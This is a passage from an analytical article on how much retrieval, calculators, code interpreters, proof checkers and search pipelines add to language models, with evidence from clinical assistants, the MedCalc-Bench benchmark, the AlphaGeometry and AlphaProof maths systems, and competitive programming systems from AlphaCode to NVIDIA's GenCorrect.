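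The way the products were accessed may have affected their scores a lot. Wu and colleagues tested some clinical products both through an API and by typing cases in by hand, and every one of these scored lower by hand. The two sets of tests were up to a few months apart, so updates may explain some of the difference. If a website also gives worse answers than an API, the NYU study underestimated OpenEvidence's underlying system, though it may have measured fairly what a doctor using the website would get.

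The studies also tested different versions of the products. NYU used a version of OpenEvidence from September 2025 for HealthBench and one from February 2026 for the real queries, while Feng used one from June 2026. Feng's OpenAI and Anthropic models were also newer, but physicians do not always prefer a newer model's answers. GPT-5.2 came second in the NYU physicians' ratings, while GPT-5.5 came last with Feng's physicians, probably in part because its answers were short.

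The grading method can also change how the systems rank. The NYU evaluation scored clarity separately, and OpenEvidence lost marks for how its answers were organised. Feng's graders saw all the answers in a uniform format and did not rate clarity. NOHARM does not score clarity either, so an answer that lists every test, warning and follow-up visit can do very well there even if it would irritate a physician who wanted two sentences.

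Feng and colleagues point to the different questions, the smaller number of graders at NYU and the lack of matching by specialty. They also acknowledge that better prompts might have improved the general models. NOHARM's priming results make that plausible, though better prompts only narrowed the gap in that study.

As of mid-2026, the evidence favours OpenEvidence for the kind of question doctors already send it, though the company's involvement is the main reason for doubt. The NYU result is a reason not to assume that it will give better answers to everything a hospital's staff might ask.

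### The missing base models

None of these studies shows what the specialised additions contributed, because the makers of the clinical tools don't disclose which base models they use. Vishwanath's team acknowledged that this made it hard to say why the tools had done worse. Doximity's account is typical. In *Doximity Outranks OpenEvidence, Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study*, Mullie (2026) says that Doximity Ask searches millions of publications and guidelines, uses medical calculators and drug data, and improves through physicians' corrections, but he does not name the language model that writes the answers.

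Because OpenEvidence's base model isn't named, its lead over GPT-5.5 could have several explanations. The base model might already have been better at medical questions, with retrieval adding little, or it might have been weaker and improved a great deal with retrieval. It might also have had extra medical training. Feng and colleagues credit "targeted engineering and customization", which is plausible, but their comparison can't separate the effect of that work from the effect of the base model.

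A loss to a frontier model is just as ambiguous. UpToDate's retrieval may have improved its underlying model, but not enough to match a newer frontier model. Or the retrieval may have made a strong model worse, as Kim, Sohn and colleagues found when they added conventional retrieval to GPT-5.4.

Giving the frontier models web search doesn't isolate the effect of the medical additions, because the base models may still differ. The makers could measure that effect by running their own base model without the additions on Real-POCQi's public questions, and having physicians compare its answers with the finished product's.

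## Calculators, code interpreters, solvers and proof checkers

The medical calculators in Doximity Ask are symbolic tools, which always give the same output for the same input. This makes their effect easier to trace than that of retrieval. Language models can use symbolic tools to compute results and to check them.

To use one of these tools, the model translates the problem into a form the tool accepts, such as an equation, a program or a list of logical statements, and the tool works out the answer. The tool receives only the translation, so if the model translates the problem wrongly, the tool will correctly solve a different problem from the one asked.

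In checking, the model proposes a complete answer and the tool accepts or rejects it. Programmers check code by running it against tests, and mathematicians check proofs with Lean, a program that verifies every step. A checker doesn't supply answers, so it helps only if the model can sometimes find a right one and gets more than one try. Its approval also covers only the formal statement it was given. In Lean's natural numbers, for instance, 3 − 5 equals 0 because there are no negative numbers, so someone who copies a formula from a paper symbol by symbol can end up with a verified proof of a different theorem.

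### A kidney calculation, with and without code

Zhong, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes*, give the case of an 87-year-old man who is 163 cm tall and weighs 48 kg. His blood contains 1.4 mg/dL of creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys remove. His doctor needs his creatinine clearance, an estimate of kidney function that affects the dose of many drugs. The Cockcroft-Gault formula for men is

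clearance = (140 − age) × weight / (72 × creatinine)

The question also requires an adjusted weight if the patient is heavier than the ideal for his height. He weighs 48 kg and his ideal weight is 59.6 kg, so the calculation uses his actual weight, and the answer is 53 × 48 / (72 × 1.4) = 25.2 mL per minute.

A model without code has to recall the formula, pick the right weight and do the arithmetic while writing its reply. If it used the ideal weight by mistake, it would get 31.3 even if its arithmetic was correct. That error could matter, because 30 is a common threshold for changing a drug's dose.

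With code, the model only has to copy the man's sex, age, height, weight and creatinine from the notes into a form. A program containing the formula and the weight rule then calculates the result. But the program can't check whether the form is correct. If the notes also recorded a creatinine of 1.0 from another day and the model copied that value, the program would return 35.3.

### How much of the gain comes from the code

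*MedCalc-Bench* (Khandekar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tests this kind of task with 55 medical calculators. Each model receives a patient's notes and a question, and most numerical answers must be within 5% of the reference answer. Without tools, GPT-4 scored 37.9% when it reasoned step by step and 50.9% when the prompt also contained a worked example for the same calculator.

In the run without a worked example, GPT-4 got 62% of the questions wrong. Its first mistake was using the wrong formula or rule in 35% of all questions, misreading the notes in 19% and making an arithmetic error in 8%. Perfect arithmetic alone could therefore have raised its score by only about 8 percentage points.

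Later experiments confirm that the formula matters more than the arithmetic. In *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, Krohn-Grimberghe (2026) pasted each calculator's formula and scoring rules into the prompt. This raised the score of GLM-4.6V, a mid-range Chinese model, from 51.9% to 81.5% on MedCalc-Bench Verified, the corrected version of the benchmark. Its successor, GLM-4.7, was tested on a quarter of the questions, and its score rose from 36.0% to 85.5%.

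The newer model did much worse without the formula, which is odd. Both models had access to Python, and Krohn-Grimberghe suspects that GLM-4.6V sometimes used it, though the prompt didn't tell it to. If so, its score of 51.9% does not measure the model alone. A tester who wants a baseline without tools has to switch them off, or at least record when the model uses them.

Zhong and colleagues separated the contributions further. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to fill in the forms, and had the much stronger GPT-5.5 write a Python program for each calculator. In one version GPT-5.5 wrote the programs from memory. In another it worked from rules found online, tested each program on eight training examples and had up to four rounds to repair it. These are the results on the 1,100 test questions:

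| Setup | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Qwen3-8B answers directly | 69.5% |
| Qwen3-8B fills in the form, GPT-5.5 wrote the programs from memory | 73.3% |
| Qwen3-8B fills in the form, GPT-5.5 looked up the rules and tested the programs | 86.7% |
| The same tested programs with correct forms | 94.9% |

Writing code from memory raised the score by only 3.8 points over using no code. Looking up the rules and testing the programs added another 13.5 points. The team didn't measure the effects of those two steps separately, and GPT-5.5 may also have learned the benchmark's conventions for rounding and units from the tests. Knowing those conventions would help less in a hospital.

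The best setup still got 146 questions wrong. In 80 of these, Qwen3-8B had filled in the form incorrectly. For example, it failed to infer that a patient taking atorvastatin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, had high cholesterol, so his heart-risk score was 4 instead of 5. The other 66 errors were in the program or its output, after the form had been filled in correctly. The steroid converter, for instance, looked for the word "cortisone" before "hydrocortisone", which contains it, so it treated hydrocortisone as cortisone and returned 4.89 mg instead of 6.03. Eight test examples had not revealed this mistake, and the program would repeat it for every such patient.

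This is a useful test of what the programs add to a small model, but GPT-5.5 contributed its own knowledge to the programs, and the study doesn't report how well GPT-5.5 answers the questions itself. Zhong and colleagues cite an outside result of 86.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a general model, with an ordinary Python interpreter, which is indistinguishable from their 86.7%. A hospital with access to a strong general model may therefore gain no accuracy from 55 purpose-built programs. The small model can, however, run on the hospital's own computers, and it took under three seconds per case.

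In an earlier study, *Large language model agents can use tools to perform clinical calculations*, Goodell, Chu and colleagues (2025) found a much larger benefit from task-specific calculators. They compared retrieval, a code interpreter and these calculators over 10,000 trials. The calculators helped most, cutting the share of wrong answers from 88% to 16% for Llama-based systems and from 64% to 4.8% for GPT-based ones. This fits the later results, because a task-specific calculator supplies the right formula as well as the arithmetic, while with a code interpreter the model still has to supply the formula.

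### Errors in the answer key

To produce MedCalc-Bench's own answers, GPT-4 extracted values from patient notes and scripts turned those values into scores. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) estimates that for at least 27% of the test questions, the original answer was wrong or the notes didn't contain enough information to answer. Some errors came from misread notes and others from the scripts. Krohn-Grimberghe found that a misspelling of "liver disease" in one script had removed the liver points from the score of every patient with the condition.

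Ye and colleagues had several copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro, with search and code, recalculate the answers. Physicians then worked out 50 of the most disputed cases themselves, agreeing with the new answers in 37 and the original ones in 10. Four frontier models with search and code scored between 62.5% and 69.4% against the original answers, and 16 to 23 points higher against the new ones. A model with similar tools produced most of the new answers, so they may contain some of the same mistakes that the graded models make. But the physicians' results leave little doubt that the original answers were less accurate.

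The correction is about as large as the gain that Zhong's team got from tools, so scores from different versions of the benchmark can't be compared. Krohn-Grimberghe lists a score of 61.3% for Anthropic's test of Claude Opus 4.5 on MedCalc-Bench with Python. Ye and colleagues conclude from their attempt to reproduce this result that Anthropic probably used the original answers. The gap between that score and the 86.2% for Sonnet 4.6 is therefore a poor measure of how much Claude improved.

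### Models that ignore or misuse their tools

Models don't always use the tools they are given. In *MedMCP-Calc* (2026), a benchmark where models have to find the right medical calculator and the patient's data themselves, Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 3.93 Python calls and GPT-5 only 0.06. GPT-5's score on that test therefore mostly reflects how it performs without Python, even though Python was available.

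*Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) tested many models on MedCalc-Bench with and without a calculator and a restricted code interpreter. Some models improved a lot with the tools, including MiniMax M2 and the small Olmo 3 7B, while others got clearly worse. The gpt-oss models and most of the Qwen models trained to reason at length hardly changed.

The team also counted the answers that went from right to wrong when the tools were on, and looked at why:

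| Model | Right answers lost, out of 1,100 questions | A common reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 44 | In 13 cases, the tool returned the right value and the model submitted a different one |
| GPT-5.1 | 54 | In 24 cases, the model never called a tool |
| GLM-4.7 | 219 | In about 100 cases, the grading software couldn't read the final answer |

The tools caused only some of these losses. When GPT-5.1 answers a question correctly in one run but incorrectly in another where it calls no tool, the difference is probably due to ordinary variation between runs. Warner and colleagues ran each version of the test only once. Their software may also have discarded GPT-5.1's earlier reasoning between tool calls. GLM-4.7's losses are largely due to a formatting problem. A tester who reported only the drop in accuracy would probably attribute all of it to the calculator.

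### Programs, solvers and planners

Handing the computation to a program became popular in 2022 with PAL (program-aided language models). Luyu Gao and colleagues asked Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code, to answer school maths problems by writing a short Python program instead of working them out in text. On GSM8K, a standard set of such problems, the model scored 65.6% when it reasoned in text and 72.0% with PAL. When the team replaced the numbers with much larger ones, the score for text reasoning fell below 25%, while PAL still scored about 61%. The larger numbers didn't change the logic of the problems, so most of that gap must come from arithmetic.

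Other researchers used the same division of labour for logic and planning. In Logic-LM (2023), a language model translates a puzzle into formal logic and a solver draws the conclusion. Averaged over five sets of problems, accuracy was 18.4% higher, in relative terms, than when the model reasoned in text. In LLM+P (2023), GPT-4 translates planning problems into the input language of a classical planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading to a goal. On 20 block-stacking problems, GPT-4 alone solved fewer than a third, while LLM+P solved 90%. Without an example of a correct translation in the prompt, though, GPT-4 couldn't write usable input for the planner.

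Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1-preview have since taken over much of this work. In 2024, Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues gave o1-preview 600 block-stacking problems without a planner, and it solved 97.8%, compared with 62.6% for the best older model in their test. But o1-preview solved only about 24% of a set of longer problems, while a classical planner solved every problem quickly and at almost no cost.

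OpenAI reported in 2025 that its reasoning model o4-mini scored 92.7% on that year's AIME, a US mathematics competition, without tools and 99.5% with Python. The competition has 30 problems a year, so using Python added about two correct answers.

### The same model with tools on and off

Tools still make a clear difference on harder and broader questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions from many academic fields, Google reported in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro scored 37.5% without tools and 45.8% with web search and code execution. In February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 40% without tools and 53% with them. Both models have since had successors. These results compare the same model with and without tools, and most of the evidence on clinical and legal assistants lacks such a matched comparison.

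Gemini's 8.3-point gain means the tools corrected at least 13% of its wrong answers, and more if they also made any right answers wrong. The scores don't show which tool was responsible. Search can supply an obscure fact, and sometimes the exam question itself, since people discuss the questions online. Code can help only with questions that involve calculation.

### From geometry engines to olympiad proofs in plain language

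In mathematics, researchers have used symbolic tools for both jobs. Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, published in January 2024, solves geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. A symbolic engine deduces everything it can from the facts in the problem. Many olympiad problems can't be solved that way, because the proof needs a point or line that isn't in the diagram. When the engine gets stuck, a language model proposes one, and the engine tries again. Google DeepMind trained the model on about 100 million computer-generated proofs.

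They also tested the parts separately on 30 past olympiad problems, which makes this one of the clearest examples of how a model and a tool combine:

| System | Problems solved, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 0 |
| Symbolic engine alone | 14 |
| Symbolic engine, with GPT-4 proposing constructions | 15 |
| Symbolic engine, with the specially trained model (AlphaGeometry) | 25 |

AlphaGeometry's engine solved almost half the problems without a language model, and adding a general model solved only one more. The large gain, to 25 problems, came from adding a model trained for this one task. Comparing AlphaGeometry only with GPT-4 would not show that the engine alone accounted for most of those 25.

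AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind announced in July 2024, uses a language model to propose proof steps in the formal language Lean, which rejects any that don't follow. The verified proofs then become training data, so people don't have to grade them. On the problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six and an improved AlphaGeometry solved a fourth. Their 28 points out of 42 would have earned a silver medal, one point short of gold. However, people had to translate the problems into formal language first. The systems also took up to three days on some problems, while contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours.

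A year later, the formal tools were no longer needed for this contest. In July 2025, experimental reasoning models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, scoring 35 points, enough for a gold medal. They read the problems in English and wrote their proofs in ordinary prose within the contest's time limit. OpenAI said its model used no tools. People graded the proofs because no program had checked them.

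The scores of 28 and 35 aren't perfectly comparable because the problems change each year, and both companies let their models do an enormous amount of reasoning. Google's Deep Think also explores several approaches in parallel, which is a form of orchestration. But the 2025 results show that a model can reach this level without using a proof checker during the test. Checkers may still be useful for training, or for proofs so long that few people can grade them.

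### The Aaronson-Ambainis proof

By late 2026, checkers had become important for that last purpose. In October, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, some with proofs that Lean had verified. One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous conjecture about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. Aaronson reported on his theoretical computer science blog, *Shtetl-Optimized*, that hardly any human had yet understood any of the proofs. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, found the paper almost impossible to read without AI help. Lean can verify such a proof even when no person has followed it, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement is the one they care about.

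A month later, the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of a conjecture that Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had posed almost two decades earlier. The conjecture concerns how much faster a quantum computer can be than an ordinary one on random input. Speed is measured by how many times the computer has to read the input, a long string of 0s and 1s. If a quantum computer reads the input *T* times and outputs yes or no, the probability that it outputs yes is a polynomial in the input bits, with degree at most 2*T* and values between 0 and 1.

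The conjecture is about the influence of a single bit on such a polynomial. To find it, flip the bit, square the change in the polynomial's value, and average over all inputs. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) has a small example with four bits:

*f* = 0.1 + 0.5*x*₄ + 0.2*x*₁*x*₂ + 0.1*x*₃

Flipping *x*₄ always changes *f* by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. Flipping *x*₁ changes *f* by 0.2 when *x*₂ is 1 and not at all when *x*₂ is 0, so its influence is 0.02, and the same holds for *x*₂ with the roles reversed. The influence of *x*₃ is 0.01. So *x*₄ matters far more than the other bits. The conjecture is that every such polynomial, however many bits it has, has at least one bit with substantial influence, unless its value hardly varies or its degree is very high.

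An ordinary computer can use this to imitate the quantum one. It reads the most influential bit, puts its value into the polynomial, finds the most influential remaining bit, and repeats. Eventually the polynomial is nearly constant, and the computer can predict the quantum computer's answer for most inputs without reading many bits. An exponential saving on yes-or-no questions is therefore impossible unless the input has some special structure. Shor's algorithm for factoring large numbers relies on such structure, so the theorem doesn't affect it.

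PSI found a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture with a research system it had built, running a non-public Anthropic model. The system had a complete proof on the third day and later improved the result twice. Lean accepted both the first proof and the final version. According to 凤凰网's *PSI称用Anthropic未公开模型3天证明量子计算重要猜想，成果尚待独立审查* (2026), a Chinese news report, AI models also wrote the mathematical statements and the draft paper, which one PSI researcher reviewed. Lean's acceptance alone does not show that an AI-written statement matches the conjecture. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, cites as a second reason for confidence that experts had gone through the proof and understood it. Four researchers from MIT and Stanford have written their own exposition of the proof.

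The proof shows what a strong model and a research system can do together, but not what the system added. PSI describes a run with the system and gives no result for the same model without it. Aaronson, who knew about the proof weeks before the announcement, writes that he doesn't know what role the system played compared with the model. Outsiders can't test the model without the system, because Anthropic hasn't released the model and PSI hasn't said which one it used.

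Aaronson was surprised that the conjecture was missing from OpenAI's 372 results, since he assumes that OpenAI had tried it. If he is right, a strong model did not solve it automatically, so PSI's system may have made a difference. But nobody outside OpenAI knows how hard the company tried, and Anthropic's model might have been better suited to the problem than OpenAI's.

Lean's contribution is just as uncertain. PSI reports that Lean accepted the finished proof, which would make Lean a final check. If the system used Lean to reject failed attempts, Lean may also have helped find the proof. To separate these effects, PSI would need to test the bare model on several open problems with the same computing time, both with and without Lean, since success or failure on a single problem could be luck.

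## How competitive programming moved from search pipelines to general models

Competitive programming is a good source of the kind of comparison that PSI's proof lacks. Every contest problem has hidden tests, so a computer can mark thousands of attempts, and researchers can score the same model with and without the software around it. New contests also supply problems that no existing model has trained on. Between 2022 and 2026, general models took over much of the work of hand-written search programs, although the winners of 2026 still used some software around the model.

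### How AlphaCode chose ten programs from a million

AlphaCode solved a problem called Backspace, which gives two strings of letters. You type the first string letter by letter, but you may press the backspace key instead of any letter. The program has to decide whether you can end up with the second string. For example, you can turn "ababa" into "ba" by pressing backspace in place of the first and fourth letters. Besides the hidden tests, the problem comes with four example tests, each a pair of strings with its answer.

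Li and colleagues trained AlphaCode's models from scratch for competitive programming instead of building on a general model. AlphaCode's score therefore can't show how much a search program improves a general model.

For each problem, the model wrote up to a million programs, half in Python and half in C++. The team put random topic labels and difficulty ratings in the prompts to make the programs more varied. The system then ran every program on the example tests and threw out the ones that failed, about 99%. For about one problem in ten, no program passed.

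A program can pass the example tests and still be wrong. In Backspace, a program that only checks whether the first string ends with the second gets all four examples right. But it would wrongly answer no for "abc" and "a", since you can type a and b, then press backspace instead of c. To tell such programs apart, a separate model wrote extra test inputs, and the system grouped programs that gave the same outputs, which doesn't require knowing the right outputs. The system then submitted one program from each group, starting with the largest, up to a limit of ten. Li and colleagues found that this order worked best, perhaps because correct programs behave alike while incorrect ones fail in many different ways.

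AlphaCode solved 34.2% of held-out CodeContests problems with at most ten submissions each. Its developers also simulated its entry in ten past contests on Codeforces, a website that holds live programming competitions. On average it ranked in the top 54.3%, and its estimated rating of 1238 was higher than that of 72% of recently active users. Contests penalise slow submissions, so the average rank could have ranged from the top 48.4% to the top 77.2%, depending on the time penalty. No computer system had reached this level in programming contests before 2022.

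### One attempt or five

A score like AlphaCode's depends on how many programs a system may write and how many it may submit. The usual measure is pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* programs is correct. To estimate it for one problem, a tester has the model write *n* programs, where *n* is at least *k*, and counts the correct ones, *c*. Then

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

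where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of *k* programs that contain no correct one. A benchmark score is the average over all its problems.

If a model writes ten programs and two are correct, pass@1 is 1 − 8/10 = 0.20. Of the 252 ways to choose five of the ten programs, 56 contain only wrong ones, so pass@5 is 1 − 56/252 = 0.78.

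The model and its programs are the same in both cases. A pipeline that only submitted five of this model's programs would appear to add 58 percentage points if its pass@5 were compared with the base model's pass@1, even though it added nothing. A pipeline's pass@5 therefore has to be compared with the base model's pass@5.

Pass@*k* also depends on having a way to recognise the correct program among the *k*. A contest judge does this by running tests, but a programmer at work may have none. For AlphaCode, Li and colleagues used a stricter measure, 10@*k*, in which the system writes *k* programs but may submit only ten. It therefore has to be good at choosing programs as well as writing them.

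### AlphaCodium's hundred calls to GPT-4

Unlike AlphaCode, AlphaCodium is an overlay, a program that directs calls to a general model. Ridnik, Kredo and Friedman (2024) tested it with GPT-4 and two other models in *Code Generation with AlphaCodium*.

The program first prompts the model to restate the problem in bullet points and explain the answer to each example test. The model then describes two or three possible solutions, ranks them, and writes six to eight more tests before writing any code. The program runs the code first on the example tests and then on the model's own, sending any error back to the model to fix.

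The method relies on tests being easier to write than solutions. For Backspace, a model could work out that "abc" and "a" should give yes, even if it had no general method. That test would reveal the fault in the program that only compares endings. But the model also writes some wrong tests, and changing a program to pass them could make it worse. Ridnik and colleagues therefore required the code to still pass, after each fix, every test it had passed before.

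With a single well-designed prompt, GPT-4 had a pass@5 of 19% on the CodeContests validation problems and 12% on the test problems. With AlphaCodium, it reached 44% and 29%, solving about 28 more of the 165 test problems. On the test problems, AlphaCodium also raised GPT-3.5 from 8% to 17% and the open model DeepSeek-33B from 12% to 24%.

These comparisons use the same base model and the same number of submissions, but AlphaCodium does more work for each submission. It calls the model 15 to 20 times per solution, or about 100 times for five submissions, compared with five calls for five direct prompts. It also runs the code and reports the errors, which a single prompt can't do. The results are good evidence that AlphaCodium as a whole helped GPT-4, but they don't show how much of the gain came from the tests and how much from the extra calls.

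Ridnik and colleagues also compare their 29% with AlphaCode's 28%. They used a general model that was available to anyone, and made about 1,000 times fewer calls. They report the difference as four orders of magnitude because they count a million calls for AlphaCode's result, but by Li and colleagues' definition, that score comes from 100,000 programs per problem.

### o1-ioi and o3

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that a general model outperformed a system with a hand-designed pipeline. Both attempted the six problems of the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for secondary-school students. Each problem is worth 100 points, with partial credit for solving subtasks, and the contest allows 50 submissions per problem.

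The system with the pipeline, o1-ioi, was a version of OpenAI's reasoning model o1 with further training on programming. OpenAI trained its successor, o3, with much more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers.

| | o1-ioi | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| What the model sees | One subtask at a time | The whole problem |
| Programs written | 10,000 per subtask | 1,024 per problem |
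| How OpenAI chose 50 to submit | Grouping by output, then a score with weights tuned on past IOI problems | The 50 that used the most computation |
| IOI 2024 score, out of 600 | 213 | 395.64 |
| Codeforces rating | 2214 | 2724 |

o3 easily passed the gold medal threshold of about 360 points, while o1-ioi placed in the 49th percentile. o1-ioi competed live, whereas OpenAI tested o3 after the event. But o3's training data ended before the contest, and a search of that data found no sign of the problems.

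OpenAI also measured what the pipeline added to o1-ioi's model. Fifty programs picked at random would have scored an average of 156 points at the IOI, so the pipeline's selection added 57. When OpenAI allowed 10,000 submissions per problem and dropped the selection, the score rose to 362.14. The model had therefore written programs good enough for a gold medal, but the pipeline didn't select them.

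On Codeforces problems, the fine-tuned model had a rating of 1807 without the pipeline. Rejecting programs that failed the example tests raised it to 2092, and the full pipeline raised it to 2214. This was a large gain, since a 400-point lead means about a 91% chance of finishing ahead of the other competitor. About 70% of the gain came from the example tests, which were the simplest step. The next model, o3, was rated 510 points higher than the full system.

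OpenAI argues that o3 had learned to do much of the pipeline's work itself. When an answer is hard to check, o3 often writes a second, slow but simple program and compares its outputs with those of the first program on small inputs. For Backspace, the slow program could try every combination of key presses on short strings. Nobody had programmed this strategy into o3. However, OpenAI's comparison of o3 with o1-ioi changed both the model and the pipeline. OpenAI didn't run o3 with o1-ioi's pipeline, so we can't tell from the results whether that pipeline would have helped o3 too.

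#### The selection that o3 kept

o3's results also came from many attempts. In the Codeforces test, it wrote 1,162 programs for each problem, and a learned scoring function ranked them. OpenAI counted a problem as solved if any of ten submissions passed.

The appendix lists how many of the programs were correct for each of 102 problems. On one hard problem, 239 of the 1,162 (21%) were correct, so ten programs chosen at random had a 90% chance of including a correct one. On another, only six were correct, which reduced that chance to about 5%, but the ranking put a correct program first.

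Summed over all 102 problems, these figures imply that one random program per problem would solve about 46 problems, and ten would solve about 62. The ranked submissions solved 73, and the rating of 2724 is for that setup. Someone who asks the same model, o3, for a single program should expect a success rate closer to 46 in 102.

### Both companies' entries at the 2025 ICPC finals

At the 2025 World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), teams of three university students had five hours to solve 12 problems, with no partial credit. OpenAI's system solved all 12 and Google's solved 10, while the best human team solved 11. The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025) reports that OpenAI's system had the same five hours as the students and that an official ICPC judge marked its answers.

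Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's Mostafa Rohaninejad as saying that the company used "no bespoke test-time harness whatsoever" and did not train any model specifically for the contest. But the system still combined two models, GPT-5 and an experimental reasoning model. Both wrote solutions, and the experimental model chose which to submit. The models could run their code but had no internet access.

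The system solved 11 problems on its first submission, all with solutions from GPT-5. The experimental model solved the last problem on the ninth submission. The models may have written and tested many programs before submitting one. Rohaninejad's statement doesn't include the total number of programs, so the result can't be converted into a pass@1 score for GPT-5.

Google's system also combined many attempts. Lin and Cheng (2025), in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals*, say that several Gemini agents each proposed solutions, ran code and tests, then improved their solutions using all the attempts. Google had trained the model on very hard programming problems.

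The ICPC confirmed that Google's solutions were correct, but didn't check the system that produced them. A commenter on jonathanirvings's Codeforces blog objected that OpenAI had used a special test environment without the restrictions of the championship's environment. The results are therefore good evidence of what the two systems could solve, but less useful for comparing their efficiency with each other's or with a student team's.

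### AtCoder in 2026

A year later, OpenAI won both divisions of the AtCoder World Tour Finals in Japan, an event it sponsored. Its system solved all five algorithm problems and scored 8,300 points, while the best human scored 4,300, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). None of the human finalists solved problems C or E.

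Borys Minaiev of OpenAI said during the contest that the system was a model comparable to GPT-5.6, run with a small harness that let it use more computation. The system had no internet access. It needed about three hours and several failed attempts to solve problem D, which suggests that the extra computation mattered on the hardest problems. Minaiev thought OpenAI's systems could not have solved most of the problems six months earlier.

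The other division is for heuristic problems, which have no exact answer and reward the best solution a contestant can find. In 2025, the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak narrowly beat OpenAI's model in this division. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that in 2026 the organisers chose a problem designed to favour humans, and OpenAI still won by a wide margin.

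Systems built from other companies' models can win such contests too. Sakana AI's ALE-Agent, which uses several frontier models and a lot of computation, came first against 804 people in AtCoder Heuristic Contest 058. The win doesn't show how much the agent improved on the frontier models, since they might also have done well alone.

### What a pipeline still adds to open models

Samadi, Ficek and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) published more detailed measurements, using models whose weights anyone can download. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, they reached a gold-medal score on the IOI 2025 problems with gpt-oss-120b. Their pipeline, much like AlphaCode's, wrote many programs, grouped them by behaviour, ranked the groups and submitted programs from them in turn.

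In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) then combined specialised training with a new pipeline, GenCorrect. They trained two of NVIDIA's general models, the small Nemotron-3-Nano and the much larger Nemotron-3-Ultra, on another model's worked solutions to contest problems. They also trained the small model with reinforcement learning. They call the trained versions Nano-CC and Ultra-CC.

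In each round, GenCorrect has the model write up to 200 programs and submits ten that differ from one another. The judge returns a score for each subtask, and the next round's prompt includes those scores and three of the earlier programs. Five rounds use up the 50 submissions that the IOI allows. These are the average scores on IOI 2025, where the gold threshold was 438.3 out of 600:

| Setup | Small model | Large model |
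|---|---|---|
| Before special training, one program per problem | 130 | 273 |
| After training, one program per problem | 291 | 304 |
| After training, one GenCorrect round (10 submissions) | 361 | 344 |
| After training, five GenCorrect rounds (50 submissions) | 468 | 502 |
| After training, best results from 200 programs, all submitted | 461 | 505 |

The large model scores 198 points more with GenCorrect, but this compares 50 submissions with one, which is as unfair as comparing pass@5 with pass@1. In the last row, the large model writes 200 programs and keeps its best result on each subtask. It scores 505, about the same as with GenCorrect. Submitting all 200 programs would break the contest's rules, so GenCorrect's advantage is that it reaches the same level within 50 submissions, though it writes up to 1,000 programs per problem to do so.

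Choosing which programs to submit is hard. In the first round, a typical set of 200 programs from the large model contains enough correct work for about 505 points, but the ten that GenCorrect submits earn only 344. Feedback from the judge makes up the difference over the next four rounds, but a programmer without a judge would not have that feedback.

#### A live run at IOI 2026

The team ran a modified system during IOI 2026, before the problems became public. It scored 535.4 out of 600, while the best human scored 498.27 and the gold threshold was 361.12. The run was unofficial and the IOI did not supervise it. The team followed the contestants' limits on time, internet access and submissions, but used up to 760 data-centre GPUs.

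For this run, the team retrained the large model on solutions from a stronger general model, GLM-5.2. They then compressed it so that it could write programs 3.7 times as fast. Compression lowered its single-program score on IOI 2025 from 59.4% to 52.8% of the available points, which the team accepted in order to generate many more programs. In the final round, the system wrote 1,000 programs per problem, ran them on 100 generated inputs and submitted the ten that a scoring script ranked highest.

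After the contest, the standard version of GenCorrect averaged 521.7 on the same problems over five runs, with scores from 495.0 to 545.8. The live score of 535.4 lies within that range, so there is no clear evidence that the special final round helped. At least one of the standard runs scored below the best human. The results include no run of the model without a pipeline, so they don't show how much of the live score came from the model alone.

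#### Scores for a single program

Ficek and colleagues also used the same harness to score general open models on single programs. The problems came from LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of recent olympiad-level problems, and from the 2025 ICPC and IOI. These are more useful for testing 2026 models than CodeContests, whose test problems date from 2021.

| Model | LiveCodeBench Pro | ICPC 2025 | IOI 2025 |
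|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 83.8% | 65.7% | 66.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.2% | 69.6% | 56.8% |
| Ultra-CC (large, specially trained) | 74.5% | 57.4% | 50.7% |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra, its base | 72.6% | 54.0% | 45.5% |
| Nano-CC (small, specially trained) | 71.6% | 51.0% | 48.5% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano, its base | 17.6% | 16.9% | 21.7% |

Special training added 54 points to the small model's score on LiveCodeBench Pro but only 1.9 to the large model's. The two gains aren't directly comparable because the large model had less training, and it also started with far fewer errors to fix. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro beat both specially trained models on all three tests without NVIDIA's extra training. A buyer choosing among these models would therefore have gained more from picking a better general model than from specialising Nemotron-3-Ultra.

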